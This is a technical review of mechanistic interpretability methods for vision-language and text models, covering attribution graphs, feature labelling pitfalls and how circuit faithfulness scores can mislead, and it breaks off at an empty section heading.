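FLUX tends to make some objects red even when the prompt specifies another color, as with a white stop sign. In one experiment on this tendency, the graph for a "red" image feature showed contributions from text features for objects that are usually red. The researchers suppressed the "red" feature either alone or with three other features chosen in different ways, and generated 240 images for each version.

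| Features suppressed | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| "Red" only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| "Red" and the three that stood out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| "Red" and the three most often active with it | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| "Red" and three from the graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

Choosing features with the graph gave the best colours, but its lead over choosing features that are often active together was not statistically significant. It also did less damage to the objects, and nearly all of that damage came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, where the intervention destroyed the object in all 30 images. The interventions show that the graph can be used to find useful features to change, but they multiplied each feature's strength by −80, and the network never operates at such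 extreme values in ordinary use.

Like the graphs for Gemma, these have gaps because attention is frozen and the error nodes are large. For image features, other features accounted for 46% of the traced input, error nodes for 30%, and the original text and image tokens for 12%, while thresholds and pruning removed the rest. For text features, other features accounted for 84%. In this model, at least, transcoders explain much more of the processing of text than of images.

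## Naming image features and grouping them into a diagram

To make an attribution graph readable, someone has to judge what each feature represents, then how to reduce hundreds of features to a simpler diagram.

To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of inputs and pick those that activate the feature most. They look for what these inputs share and propose a label, such as "banana". The label is a guess, so they should test it on new inputs. If the label is right, pictures of bananas should activate the feature, while pictures of lemons and yellow cars should not.

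Yang and colleagues searched 28,000 images and 10,000 text excerpts for examples, but these did not always make a feature's meaning clear. One feature in the graph for a picture of a sea otter became much clearer only after they added 30 more sea otter pictures. But a feature for any wet, brown, whiskered animal would probably have activated on those pictures too. The original picture also strongly activated a feature for sea lions, and some features in later layers activated for otters, seals and beavers. Pictures of seals and beavers would therefore have tested an "otter" label better than more pictures of otters.

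### The BERT interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google described this danger for text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They examined which sentences most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of various songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

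Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also looked at random directions in the model's activations, which no one had reason to think were meaningful. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of these directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random.

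The researchers attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent that pattern. The researchers recommend checking each label on several collections.

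### When the cause lies elsewhere in the picture

An image feature's top examples are usually pictures with the most active patches highlighted. But the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, and Gemma's decoder mixes it further, so a feature may activate in one place because of something in another.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a "despair" feature in CLIP's vision encoder that was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature activated only when a frowning face was also present. Someone who looked only at the highlighted patch might have labelled the feature "floor".

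A manual check of the first 100 features in each layer found that mismatches were rare in early layers but affected about 14% of features at layer 22, including one for "three". This complicates research into how a model counts bananas, for example, because the model may not represent the number at the position of any one banana.

One test of the tracing method started with a blank image and added patches from the original in order of estimated importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when patches were chosen by tracing than when they were chosen by how active the feature was there. Mostly blank images are unusual input, but both methods were tested on them.

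### Attention rollout

Yang and colleagues used attention rollout to estimate which parts of a picture each visual token draws on. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced the method for transformers in general. It combines the attention weights of successive layers:

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(I + A^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)}\,\tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

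Each row of *A* holds the weights that one token gives to all the others, averaged over heads. The identity matrix *I* represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own information forward. Row *i* of *R* estimates how much token *i* draws on each patch, and researchers display it as a heat map over the image. Yang and colleagues used only the last few layers of the encoder and the heads with the most concentrated attention.

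The maps can become too similar to be useful. Suppose a picture has only two patches, banana and tablecloth. In every layer, the banana token gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to the tablecloth, while the tablecloth token gives 0.2 to the banana and 0.8 to itself. Including the residual stream changes these weights to 0.8 banana and 0.2 tablecloth for the banana token, and 0.1 banana and 0.9 tablecloth for the tablecloth token. After ten layers, the banana token's map is about 0.35 banana and 0.65 tablecloth, and the tablecloth token's map is about 0.32 banana and 0.68 tablecloth. The maps are almost the same, and both mostly highlight the tablecloth.

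In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this convergence in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic data, and found that it strengthened with depth. Using only the last few layers, as Yang and colleagues did, should reduce the problem, but it also ignores any mixing in earlier layers.

Rollout also ignores the information that heads move. It keeps the attention weights but drops the matrices *W_V* and *W_O*, normalisation and the MLPs. If a head gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and takes a signal of strength 0.1 from it, that patch contributes 0.09. If it gives another patch a weight of 0.1 and takes a signal of strength 2.0, that patch contributes 0.2. The map would show the first patch as nine times as important, although the second contributes more than twice as much.

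*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compares rollout maps with the outlines of foot ulcers in medical photographs. The map's highest point fell inside the ulcer 86.6% of the time, but only about 10% of its total weight did. The surrounding skin may contain information useful to the network, so this doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, but they would be a poor guide for someone trying to name a feature. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own maps sometimes failed to pick out the relevant region.

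The maps are also limited as a way to label features, because all features active at a token share the same map. If "yellow", "banana" and "three" are all active at one token, rollout can't show which part of the picture activated which feature. Han and colleagues' method can, because it traces each feature separately, but it needs a forward and a backward pass for each one.

### Reading visual tokens as text

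Another approach is to find which words a visual token resembles. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the token's vector from some layer, multiplies it by the matrix that normally scores the next word, and lists the highest-scoring vocabulary entries. A related method compares the vector with the vectors that represent words at the model's input.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that both comparisons use the wrong reference. A word's vector changes as the model processes the sentence around it. They found that visual tokens, even at the decoder's input, resemble these processed vectors more than raw vocabulary entries. They ran about three million captions through each language model, stored the processed word vectors, and searched them for the closest matches to each visual token. A patch showing a clock tower might match "clocks" in a caption about a stone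 tower with gold clocks.

The evaluation covered 15 vision-language models, with GPT-5 judging whether any of a visual token's five best matches was meaningfully connected to the picture. On average, 68% of visual tokens had such a match with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the input vocabulary and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 examples.

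The logit lens can be misleading because the matrix it uses predicts the *next* word. For a picture of the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato". Someone using only the logit lens might think the model had misread the picture.

The 68% figure includes matches that described something elsewhere in the picture or were only conceptually related to it, so it does not mean that 68% of patches had accurate labels. In a November 2026 update, the researchers reported that in three models a few text vectors were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling the vectors removed these false matches, and roughly 50 to 80% of tokens then passed at every layer.

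A text match describes a whole visual token, whereas an attribution graph needs labels for the separate features within that token. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the matches affect the model's answers. A token may resemble "clocks" without the model using that information.

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) train the connection between encoder and decoder so that visual tokens activate text features that already have labels, which avoids having to label visual features. This makes the model easier to interpret, but the labels describe a model trained to fit them. They may not describe an ordinary vision-language model, or visual patterns that the text features don't cover.

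### What a picture of Mars activates

Yang and colleagues found that a picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. In their graph, features for planets contributed to these spacecraft features. They interpret this as an association between planets and spacecraft that the model learned from images.

The activation and the connections are observations, but the interpretation depends on the label "space shuttle". Of the 28,000 images searched, 18,000 came from ImageNet, whose standard 1,000 categories include space shuttles but no planets. A feature for outer space in general, or for bright objects against black, could therefore have shuttles among its top examples because the collection had few planets. Its activation on Mars would then be ordinary recognition rather than an association between two ideas. Testing the feature on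 pictures of moons, galaxies and shuttles in daylight would help distinguish these explanations.

Their explanation of how the model does arithmetic has a similar gap. A picture of an unfinished sum such as "1 + 2" activated features for the numeral "3" in the model's middle layers. These features also activated in other contexts, including charts. The researchers suggest that the model does part of the addition visually. But they also found features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and they suspect that these features perform the addition non-visually. They acknowledge that they could not easily distinguish features that help calculate an answer from features that represent the answer afterward. Ablating the "3" features and checking whether the answer changes would show whether the model uses them, but not whether they perform the addition.

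### Why the model counted five fingers

The six-finger error is harder to interpret. When shown a picture of a six-fingered hand and asked for the number of fingers, Gemma answered "5". Its score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as "7" and "1". The graph contained a direct route from the image to a visual feature for hands, then to features for the number five, and then to the answer. Yang and colleagues propose that the model recognised a hand and answered with the usual number of fingers, without counting.

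The researchers are less consistent about what happened to the sixth finger. In the main text, they describe visual features for "6" as suppressed by stronger ones, but in the appendix they report finding no feature for six, or for six objects, in the graph. The graph contains only active features, so a feature would be missing whether it was suppressed, never learned by the transcoders, or absent from the model. The researchers lean towards blaming the encoder, partly because they found features for groups of three in other pictures.

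Results from other models show why looking at attention would not settle the question. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several vision-language models on pictures in which people had marked the region needed to answer a question. The models' later layers gave more attention to that region than to the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. However, an attention head can attend to the extra finger and extract only the information "hand".

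Highlighting the attended regions in the picture and running the model again also improved accuracy. But the encoder processes the highlighted picture again, so the improvement could come from better encoding as well as from better use of the information already encoded from the original.

Two tests together could separate the main explanations of the finger error. Researchers would need pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the hand has five or six fingers. First, they could train a classifier to tell the two apart from the visual tokens alone, then test it on hands it had not seen. Second, they could suppress the hand and "five" features in the original Gemma and see whether "6" rises above other wrong digits. The explanations predict different results:

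| Explanation | Classifier detects the sixth finger | "6" rises above "7" after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the extra finger | No | No |
| The hand-to-five route overrides a correct count | Yes | Yes |
| The decoder receives the information but never counts | Yes | No |

The second test needs ordinary hands as a control. If suppressing the same features also raises "6" for them, the model may just be choosing the next number after five. A negative result from the classifier would be convincing only if the same classifier could detect other details of similar size. Yang and colleagues do not report either test.

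### Merging features into named nodes

Once the features have labels, Yang and colleagues' experts merge similar ones into named nodes, which researchers call supernodes. They calculate the connection between two nodes by adding up the contributions between their features:

$$A_{P \to Q} = \sum_{s \in P}\,\sum_{t \in Q} A_{s \to t}$$

This can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Suppose that a "banana" node contains two features. One activates for separate bananas and contributes +0.5 to the answer "three". The other activates for overlapping bananas and contributes −0.4. The diagram shows one connection:

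$$0.5 + (-0.4) = +0.1$$

A reader would conclude that the bananas hardly affect the answer. In a picture where no bananas overlap, however, the second feature is inactive and the connection rises to +0.5, five times the value in the diagram. The reader could not predict this from the merged node. The explanation is oversimplified for that picture, even though the sum was correct for the original one. Printing the positive and negative totals separately (+0.5 and −0.4) would avoid the problem and add little to the diagram.

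Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, designed an automatic grouping method that keeps opposing features apart. For each pair of neurons in a text model, they calculate how similar the inputs that drive them are (*a*) and how similar their effects on the possible answers are (*b*). They set negative values to zero and combine the two:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If two neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects, *b* is zero, which makes *S* zero however large *a* is. On questions about state capitals, 10 to 22% of the pairs within groups produced by standard clustering methods had entirely opposite effects, compared with 0.1% or less for the new method. One of the groups the new method separated out suppressed southern capitals, and ablating it raised the probability of the correct answer, "Austin", from 96.5% to 98.4%.

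The method compares effects on the final answer, so two neurons in a group could still have opposite effects on an intermediate step. The researchers choose the number of groups themselves, which affects how much detail the diagram keeps.

### Automating the labels

Grouping features by hand takes one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Patel, Zhang and Hu had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into named groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

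They tested the groups on 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a text model. A language model read the description of a group and tried to pick which five of ten passages activated one of the group's features. It was right about 82% of the time for groups made by people and 82 to 84% for automatic ones, compared with 55% for random groups. This test measures whether a name fits the members of a group, but not whether their effects cancel out. The automatic labels were also too coarse to describe how the model does arithmetic. GPT-5 mini had no information about each feature's layer or position, and position could be important for pictures.

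A stricter way to score a label is to have a language model use it to predict how strongly a feature will activate on new inputs, then correlate the predictions with the actual activations. Arora and colleagues applied this to eight groups of neurons. Labels from a human expert and a language model did almost equally well at predicting which words drive a group (0.78 and 0.77). The language model's labels were better at predicting the group's effects on the answer (0.81 against 0.65), though the model had the advantage of submitting the best of 20 attempts.

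Scores for visual features are lower. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision encoder and image collection. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every autoencoder reproduced at least 89% of the variance in the activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee features that anyone can describe. The test may be part of the problem, because the language model was given only captions of 16 squares cut from each picture, and a caption can easily omit the detail that matters. But in a small study with 16 people and two features, people who looked at the pictures scored lower than the language model did with captions, so captions are not the only difficulty.

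*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* tests labels for features in Gemma 3's vision encoder by generating pictures from the labels. In the standard method, Gemma 3 27B labels a feature from the five pictures that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. A picture generated from the label activated the feature more than a random photograph did 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A second method adds the feature's direction to the encoder's activations for a blank white picture and prompts the model to describe the image. This method scored 68%, and combining the two scored 84%.

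Using the blank picture avoids the search for top examples, which takes most of the computation for each graph in Yang and colleagues' work. It also exposed a common mistake in the standard method. Among the 300 features in InternVL3's encoder on which the two methods differed most, there were 125 for which the standard method named an animal and the blank-picture method described the background, such as the branches a bird was sitting on. Because these features were selected for disagreement, the figure is not a general error rate.

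Hiding the inactive parts of the pictures reduced the number of such cases from 125 to 19. But it can also introduce another kind of labelling error by removing the cause of an activation, as it would for Han and colleagues' "despair" feature, where the active patch showed only floor.

All these tests of visual labels used features from vision encoders. The features in Yang and colleagues' graphs come from the decoder, where visual tokens have mixed further and text features are active too. Yang and colleagues considered automatic labelling too expensive and had human experts label the features, but did not measure how well these labels predicted activations on new pictures.

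## Scoring how well a circuit reproduces the model

Even when a circuit's parts are named accurately, researchers still need to check that they are the right parts. They usually do this by measuring faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. But a circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still lack something important or contain parts that do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their GPT-2 circuit for completeness, which means that it includes everything that matters to the task, and minimality, which means that it has no idle parts.

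### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a model has two separate routes for counting bananas, A and B, and either one is enough. With A, B or both working, the model scores "three" higher than "two" by 4.0. With neither working, the difference is 0. Real models can have this kind of redundancy, as Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects.

A circuit with only route A has a perfect faithfulness score because it reproduces the whole preference of 4.0. But someone who relied on this circuit would expect the model to stop counting if they ablated route A, when the preference would stay at 4.0.

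To test completeness, researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model, then compare what is left. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *C* the circuit, *M* the whole model and *K* any set of parts in the circuit. The following difference should be close to zero for every *K*:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Removing route A leaves the circuit with a preference of 0 and the model with 4.0. The difference is 4.0, so the circuit is incomplete.

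For minimality, each part *v* has to make a difference after the removal of some set *K*:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Once B is gone, removing A lowers the preference from 4.0 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit. Removing A while both routes are present changes nothing, so that test alone could make A look idle.

Nobody can check every subset of a realistic circuit, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same job, and found only small differences. They then searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to *K*, which produced differences of up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's preference of 3.56. Their circuit was therefore far from complete, even though its faithfulness was 87%. A simpler version without the backup heads was more faithful, differing from the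 model by 0.1 instead of 0.46, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why search methods tend to miss redundant routes. Most methods run the model on the ordinary input and replace some of its activations with those from a contrasting input. If routes A and B can each produce the answer alone, replacing only one of them leaves the answer intact. A method that scores each connection separately will therefore discard both routes. A method that deletes connections one after another will delete whichever route it tests first and keep the other, which has become essential.

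Researchers can also search in the other direction, starting with the contrasting input and restoring one part at a time. Restoring either route brings back the answer, so this search finds both. But if the model needs two parts together, restoring just one has no effect, so the search misses them. Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the results. Connections that appear only in the first search belong to parts the model needs together, those that appear only in the second are alternatives, and those in both have effects that add up. The cut-offs for the two searches have to match, or some of the additive connections end up in the wrong group.

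Chen and colleagues also use a completeness test that takes less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that performance collapses. In the banana example, removing route A leaves the preference at 4.0, so the circuit fails the test.

A circuit can also do better than the model it is supposed to explain. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 79 attention heads that kept about 60% of a model's margin between right and wrong answers. A larger set of 189 heads produced a larger margin than the intact model, because the late heads outside it mostly reduced the margin. A random set of about the same size did far worse, so the larger circuit does contain heads that matter. But someone who used the larger circuit to predict the model's behaviour would expect more confident answers than the model gives.

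### How the choice of test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit in several reasonable ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages, and from treating a head as part of the circuit only at certain words. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages (resampling) lowered the score. Ablating heads outside the circuit at every word, while leaving those inside it intact at every word, also lowered it. Computing the averages from more sentences raised it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

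The score also depended on whether the researchers ablated nodes or edges. Ablating a head (a node) changes what every later part of the model receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one part receives from another. Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies particular connections, so ablating edges is a closer test of their explanation. Edge ablation gave a median score well above 100%.

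Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the intact model has preferences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, while the circuit has 3.2 and 0.3. Averaging the preferences first gives

$$\frac{3.2 + 0.3}{4.0 + 0.1} \approx 0.85$$

Calculating a score for each prompt and then averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3.2}{4.0} + \frac{0.3}{0.1}\right) = 1.9$$

The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers either answer. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The formula that Nikankin and colleagues use for pictures also averages the scores of individual prompts, so a few such prompts could have a large effect on the average.

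Miller and colleagues argue that these differences are more than measurement error, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny model built to calculate what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input of the same length. The circuit needs this connection if ablation sets it to zero, which destroys the information, but not if ablation resamples it, which replaces the information with an identical copy.

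The same applies to wording that every prompt shares, such as "How many". A circuit for counting bananas could therefore score high with resampling and low with zeros, and both scores could be correct, because the test with zeros also requires the circuit to determine that the answer should be a number.

Because the contrasting prompts have so much influence, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without them, using gradient patterns that stay the same when a prompt is paraphrased. In two small text models, this worked about as well as attribution patching or better. But the paper evaluates the rankings by replacing components' activations with those from contrasting prompts, so the choice of contrast still affects the evaluation.

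The logit difference can also hide errors. Suppose a circuit gives "three" a logit of 10, "two" a logit of 6 and "four" a logit of 11. The difference between "three" and "two" is 4.0, as in the intact model, but the circuit answers "four". Checking how often the circuit and the model give the same answer would catch this. Another option is KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's across all possible answers.

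### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

With so many choices, it is difficult to compare circuits from different studies. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares search methods on the same text tasks, models and contrasting prompts. The benchmark also has a private test set, which for the task of choosing a name contains names that don't appear in the public training and test data.

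The benchmark scores each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. If *f(k)* is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share *k* of the connections, the two main measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio is higher when the method finds components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance is zero when circuits of every size match the model exactly. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 does better than the model, so it raises the ratio but also adds to the distance. The distance is therefore more useful for explaining what a model does, including its mistakes.

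In the pretrained models, random circuits had distances of 0.68 to 0.75. Circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients had distances of 0.00 to 0.22 when it was applied to edges and 0.18 to 0.67 when applied to nodes. Part of the gap between edges and nodes comes from how the benchmark measures size, since including a node counts as including all its outgoing connections. Still, Nikankin and colleagues' picture circuits consist of nodes, so it would be useful to know whether circuits made of edges would be smaller.

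Exact patching did not always beat the estimate. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its distance for choosing a name was 0.49, against 0.02 for the estimate. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples for it, which may explain some of the difference. It also measures each edge separately, so it can misjudge edges that matter only in combination.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams improved on the benchmark's results by combining several search methods and removing components whose contributions were unstable. All these comparisons rely on the assumption that a circuit with a better faithfulness score is a better circuit.

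### When the worse circuit has the higher score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 14 tasks. Four used small language models for which other researchers had published circuits. In one of these, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year. The other ten used small models that researchers had trained to contain a known circuit.

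The researchers based each circuit's faithfulness score on the KL divergence between its probabilities and the model's over 100 prompts. To check this score, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, including mistakes, on 100 different prompts. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a later year. They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would normally preserve more of the model's behaviour. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the check.

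They first made circuits by editing the known ones, replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them. This removed the search method as a possible source of error. On Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits when it used resampling and 53.4% when it used zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

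Zeros were sometimes a better choice than averages. When the researchers compared the published circuit for the task of choosing a name with edited versions, the misranking rate was 3.9% with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

They then ran four automated search methods 30 times on each task. EAP is attribution patching applied to edges, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. ACDC deletes edges one at a time, while Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks. The numbers in brackets are the average loss on the yardstick, in percentage points.

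| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Even with resampling, the worse circuit had the higher score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. But the average loss was at most two points, or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of these reversals may be chance differences between circuits that are about equally good.

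Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by differences in logits and in probabilities, but this did not solve the problem. Across the three kinds of ablation, all three formulas gave the worse circuit the better score in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). In 144 of these, or 0.9% of all comparisons, the loss was at least five points. Serious errors that no formula would catch were therefore uncommon among circuits from automated searches, but small differences in faithfulness are still a poor reason to choose one circuit over another.

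### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to what they call context distortion, in which the components inside a circuit run normally during the test but receive altered inputs from the parts outside it.

A neuron in the circuit might activate only if its total input exceeds 3. Suppose the banana patches supply 1.5, and parts outside the circuit supply a constant 2, regardless of the number of bananas. In the intact model, the total is 3.5 and the neuron activates. If researchers set the outside parts to zero, the total falls to 1.5 and the neuron stays inactive. The circuit then fails the test even though the neuron is working as it should. A circuit that left out this neuron and was simply biased towards answering "three" might score higher.

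To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs whose error appeared on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

This corrected 96 of the 100 errors, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred with resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component. This is good evidence that altered inputs contributed to these errors. However, 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close ranking, so it would help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Restored signals can also supply information that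 the circuit would not have computed itself, which is why the researchers don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

The yardstick is also limited because it uses resampling, which alters the circuit's inputs. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that ablating with zeros and resampling often rank circuits differently, but not that resampling ranks them correctly. As with the model that counts "x" characters, the two ablations may be testing different tasks. Using resampling for both the score and the yardstick avoids this mismatch, but misranking still occurs, so the choice of ablation can't be its only cause. The score and the yardstick also differ in their formulas and prompts.

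The metric also compares only answers. The circuits that researchers had built into ten of the models agreed with the intact models on 97 to 100% of answers, so the metric is a reasonable check on behaviour. But it doesn't prove that a high-scoring circuit is the one the model uses, because a different mechanism can give the same answers.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass all these tests and still reveal little about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked whether circuits are consistent (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specific (they differ from the circuits for other tasks). They studied six text tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each task, they built a circuit from the parts that ranked in the top 10% for at least half the examples.

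Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. When the researchers ranked the parts with integrated gradients, a typical example had 88.6% of its important parts in the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. They may do general work that almost any task requires.

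Circuits made of neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's, but the task's circuit contained only 3.9% of the neurons important to a typical example. In a smaller test on one model, sparse autoencoder features gave similar results. Finer units may therefore separate tasks better but make it harder to describe a whole task with one circuit.

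The circuits also depended on the search method. Two ways of ranking heads and MLPs produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for different tasks found with the same method had an overlap of 0.56. When studies use different methods, differences between their circuits could therefore reflect the methods more than the tasks.

Circuits for image tasks need the same check. A circuit for counting bananas might consist largely of components that help the model answer any question about a picture. If ablating the circuit for naming colours harmed counting as much as ablating the counting circuit itself, the label "counting circuit" would be misleading.

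### What ablation does to a picture

Every way of ablating an image gives the circuit unusual inputs. Setting the activations at the visual tokens to zero may create a state that no photograph would produce. A blank white picture is a possible input, but it gives a head that normally selects bananas from among other objects nothing to select from.

Averages have a different problem because images don't follow a template. The same visual token position may cover a tablecloth in one image and a face in another, so the average activation there may be unlike the activation for either.

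Swapping in activations from another photograph avoids blended activations, since the model produces each one itself. But the circuit then receives activations for the bananas from one scene and for their surroundings from another. Geng and colleagues point out that in text, too, an activation that is normal for its own prompt can disrupt the processing of a different one.

Swapping also changes what a score means. Nikankin and colleagues replace activations with those from another prompt, then measure the preference for the original answer over the other prompt's answer. Suppose that the other picture shows two bananas and the model is equally confident about both pictures. With every component ablated, the model answers "two", so its preference for "three" is about −4.0. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 then has a preference of

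$$-4.0 + 0.8 \times \big(4.0 - (-4.0)\big) = 2.4$$

With swapping, a faithfulness of 0.5 would mean that the circuit has no preference between the right and wrong answers. If ablating with zeros had left the model with no preference, the same score would mean that the circuit has a preference of 3.2.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) tests three ways of removing visual information from LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, to reduce hallucinations. Replacing it with zeros or with a vector trained to represent "no image" gave similar results. Shuffling the visual tokens was less useful, probably because enough of the picture remained for the model to use. The study didn't score circuits, so it can't show which ablation would rank them correctly.

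A more careful replacement should cause less distortion. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits of edges in image classifiers and CLIP. As replacements, they used pictures in which software had removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background, leaving the surroundings almost unchanged. They selected edges by logit difference but judged the finished circuits by accuracy, so a circuit could not score well just because the search had optimised the same measure. The models they studied do not generate text, however.

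Geng and colleagues' evidence on ranking comes only from text models, and there seems to be no published replication with a vision-language model. Context distortion could be worse for images, because an image adds hundreds of positions where the circuit may receive altered inputs, but nobody has measured this.

### A procedure for reporting a score

Researchers who publish a circuit for a visual task could report its score as follows:

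1. State whether the test removes nodes or edges, at which positions, and how it averages over prompts.
2. Score the circuit with several ablations, such as activations from a closely matched picture, averages over the dataset and zeros. Report each result separately.
3. Score random circuits of the same size under each ablation. Give them the same mix of heads and neurons, divided in the same way between the image, the question and the last token.
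4. Use held-out prompts that played no part in finding the circuit or choosing its size. Report the spread of scores and how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, including when the model is wrong.
5. Remove the circuit from the intact model to see whether another route can take over. Then remove a circuit for a different visual task of the same size and compare the damage.

The table shows invented results from the first four steps for a banana-counting circuit.

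| Ablation | Circuit's faithfulness | Average for random circuits | Same answer as the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched picture | 0.84 | 0.12 | 91 |
| Dataset average | 0.78 | 0.10 | 86 |
| Zeros | 0.31 | 0.05 | 40 |

The circuit does much better than random circuits under all three ablations, so it probably contains parts that matter for counting. The low score under zero ablation suggests that it also depends on something outside it that stays much the same from picture to picture, perhaps the parts that make the model answer with a number. Reporting only the 0.84 would hide this dependence.

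## When rival explanations pass the same test

A circuit can score well under several kinds of ablation and still describe the wrong mechanism, because a different circuit might score just as well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, which is all the usual faithfulness score measures. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

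### One truth table, two mechanisms

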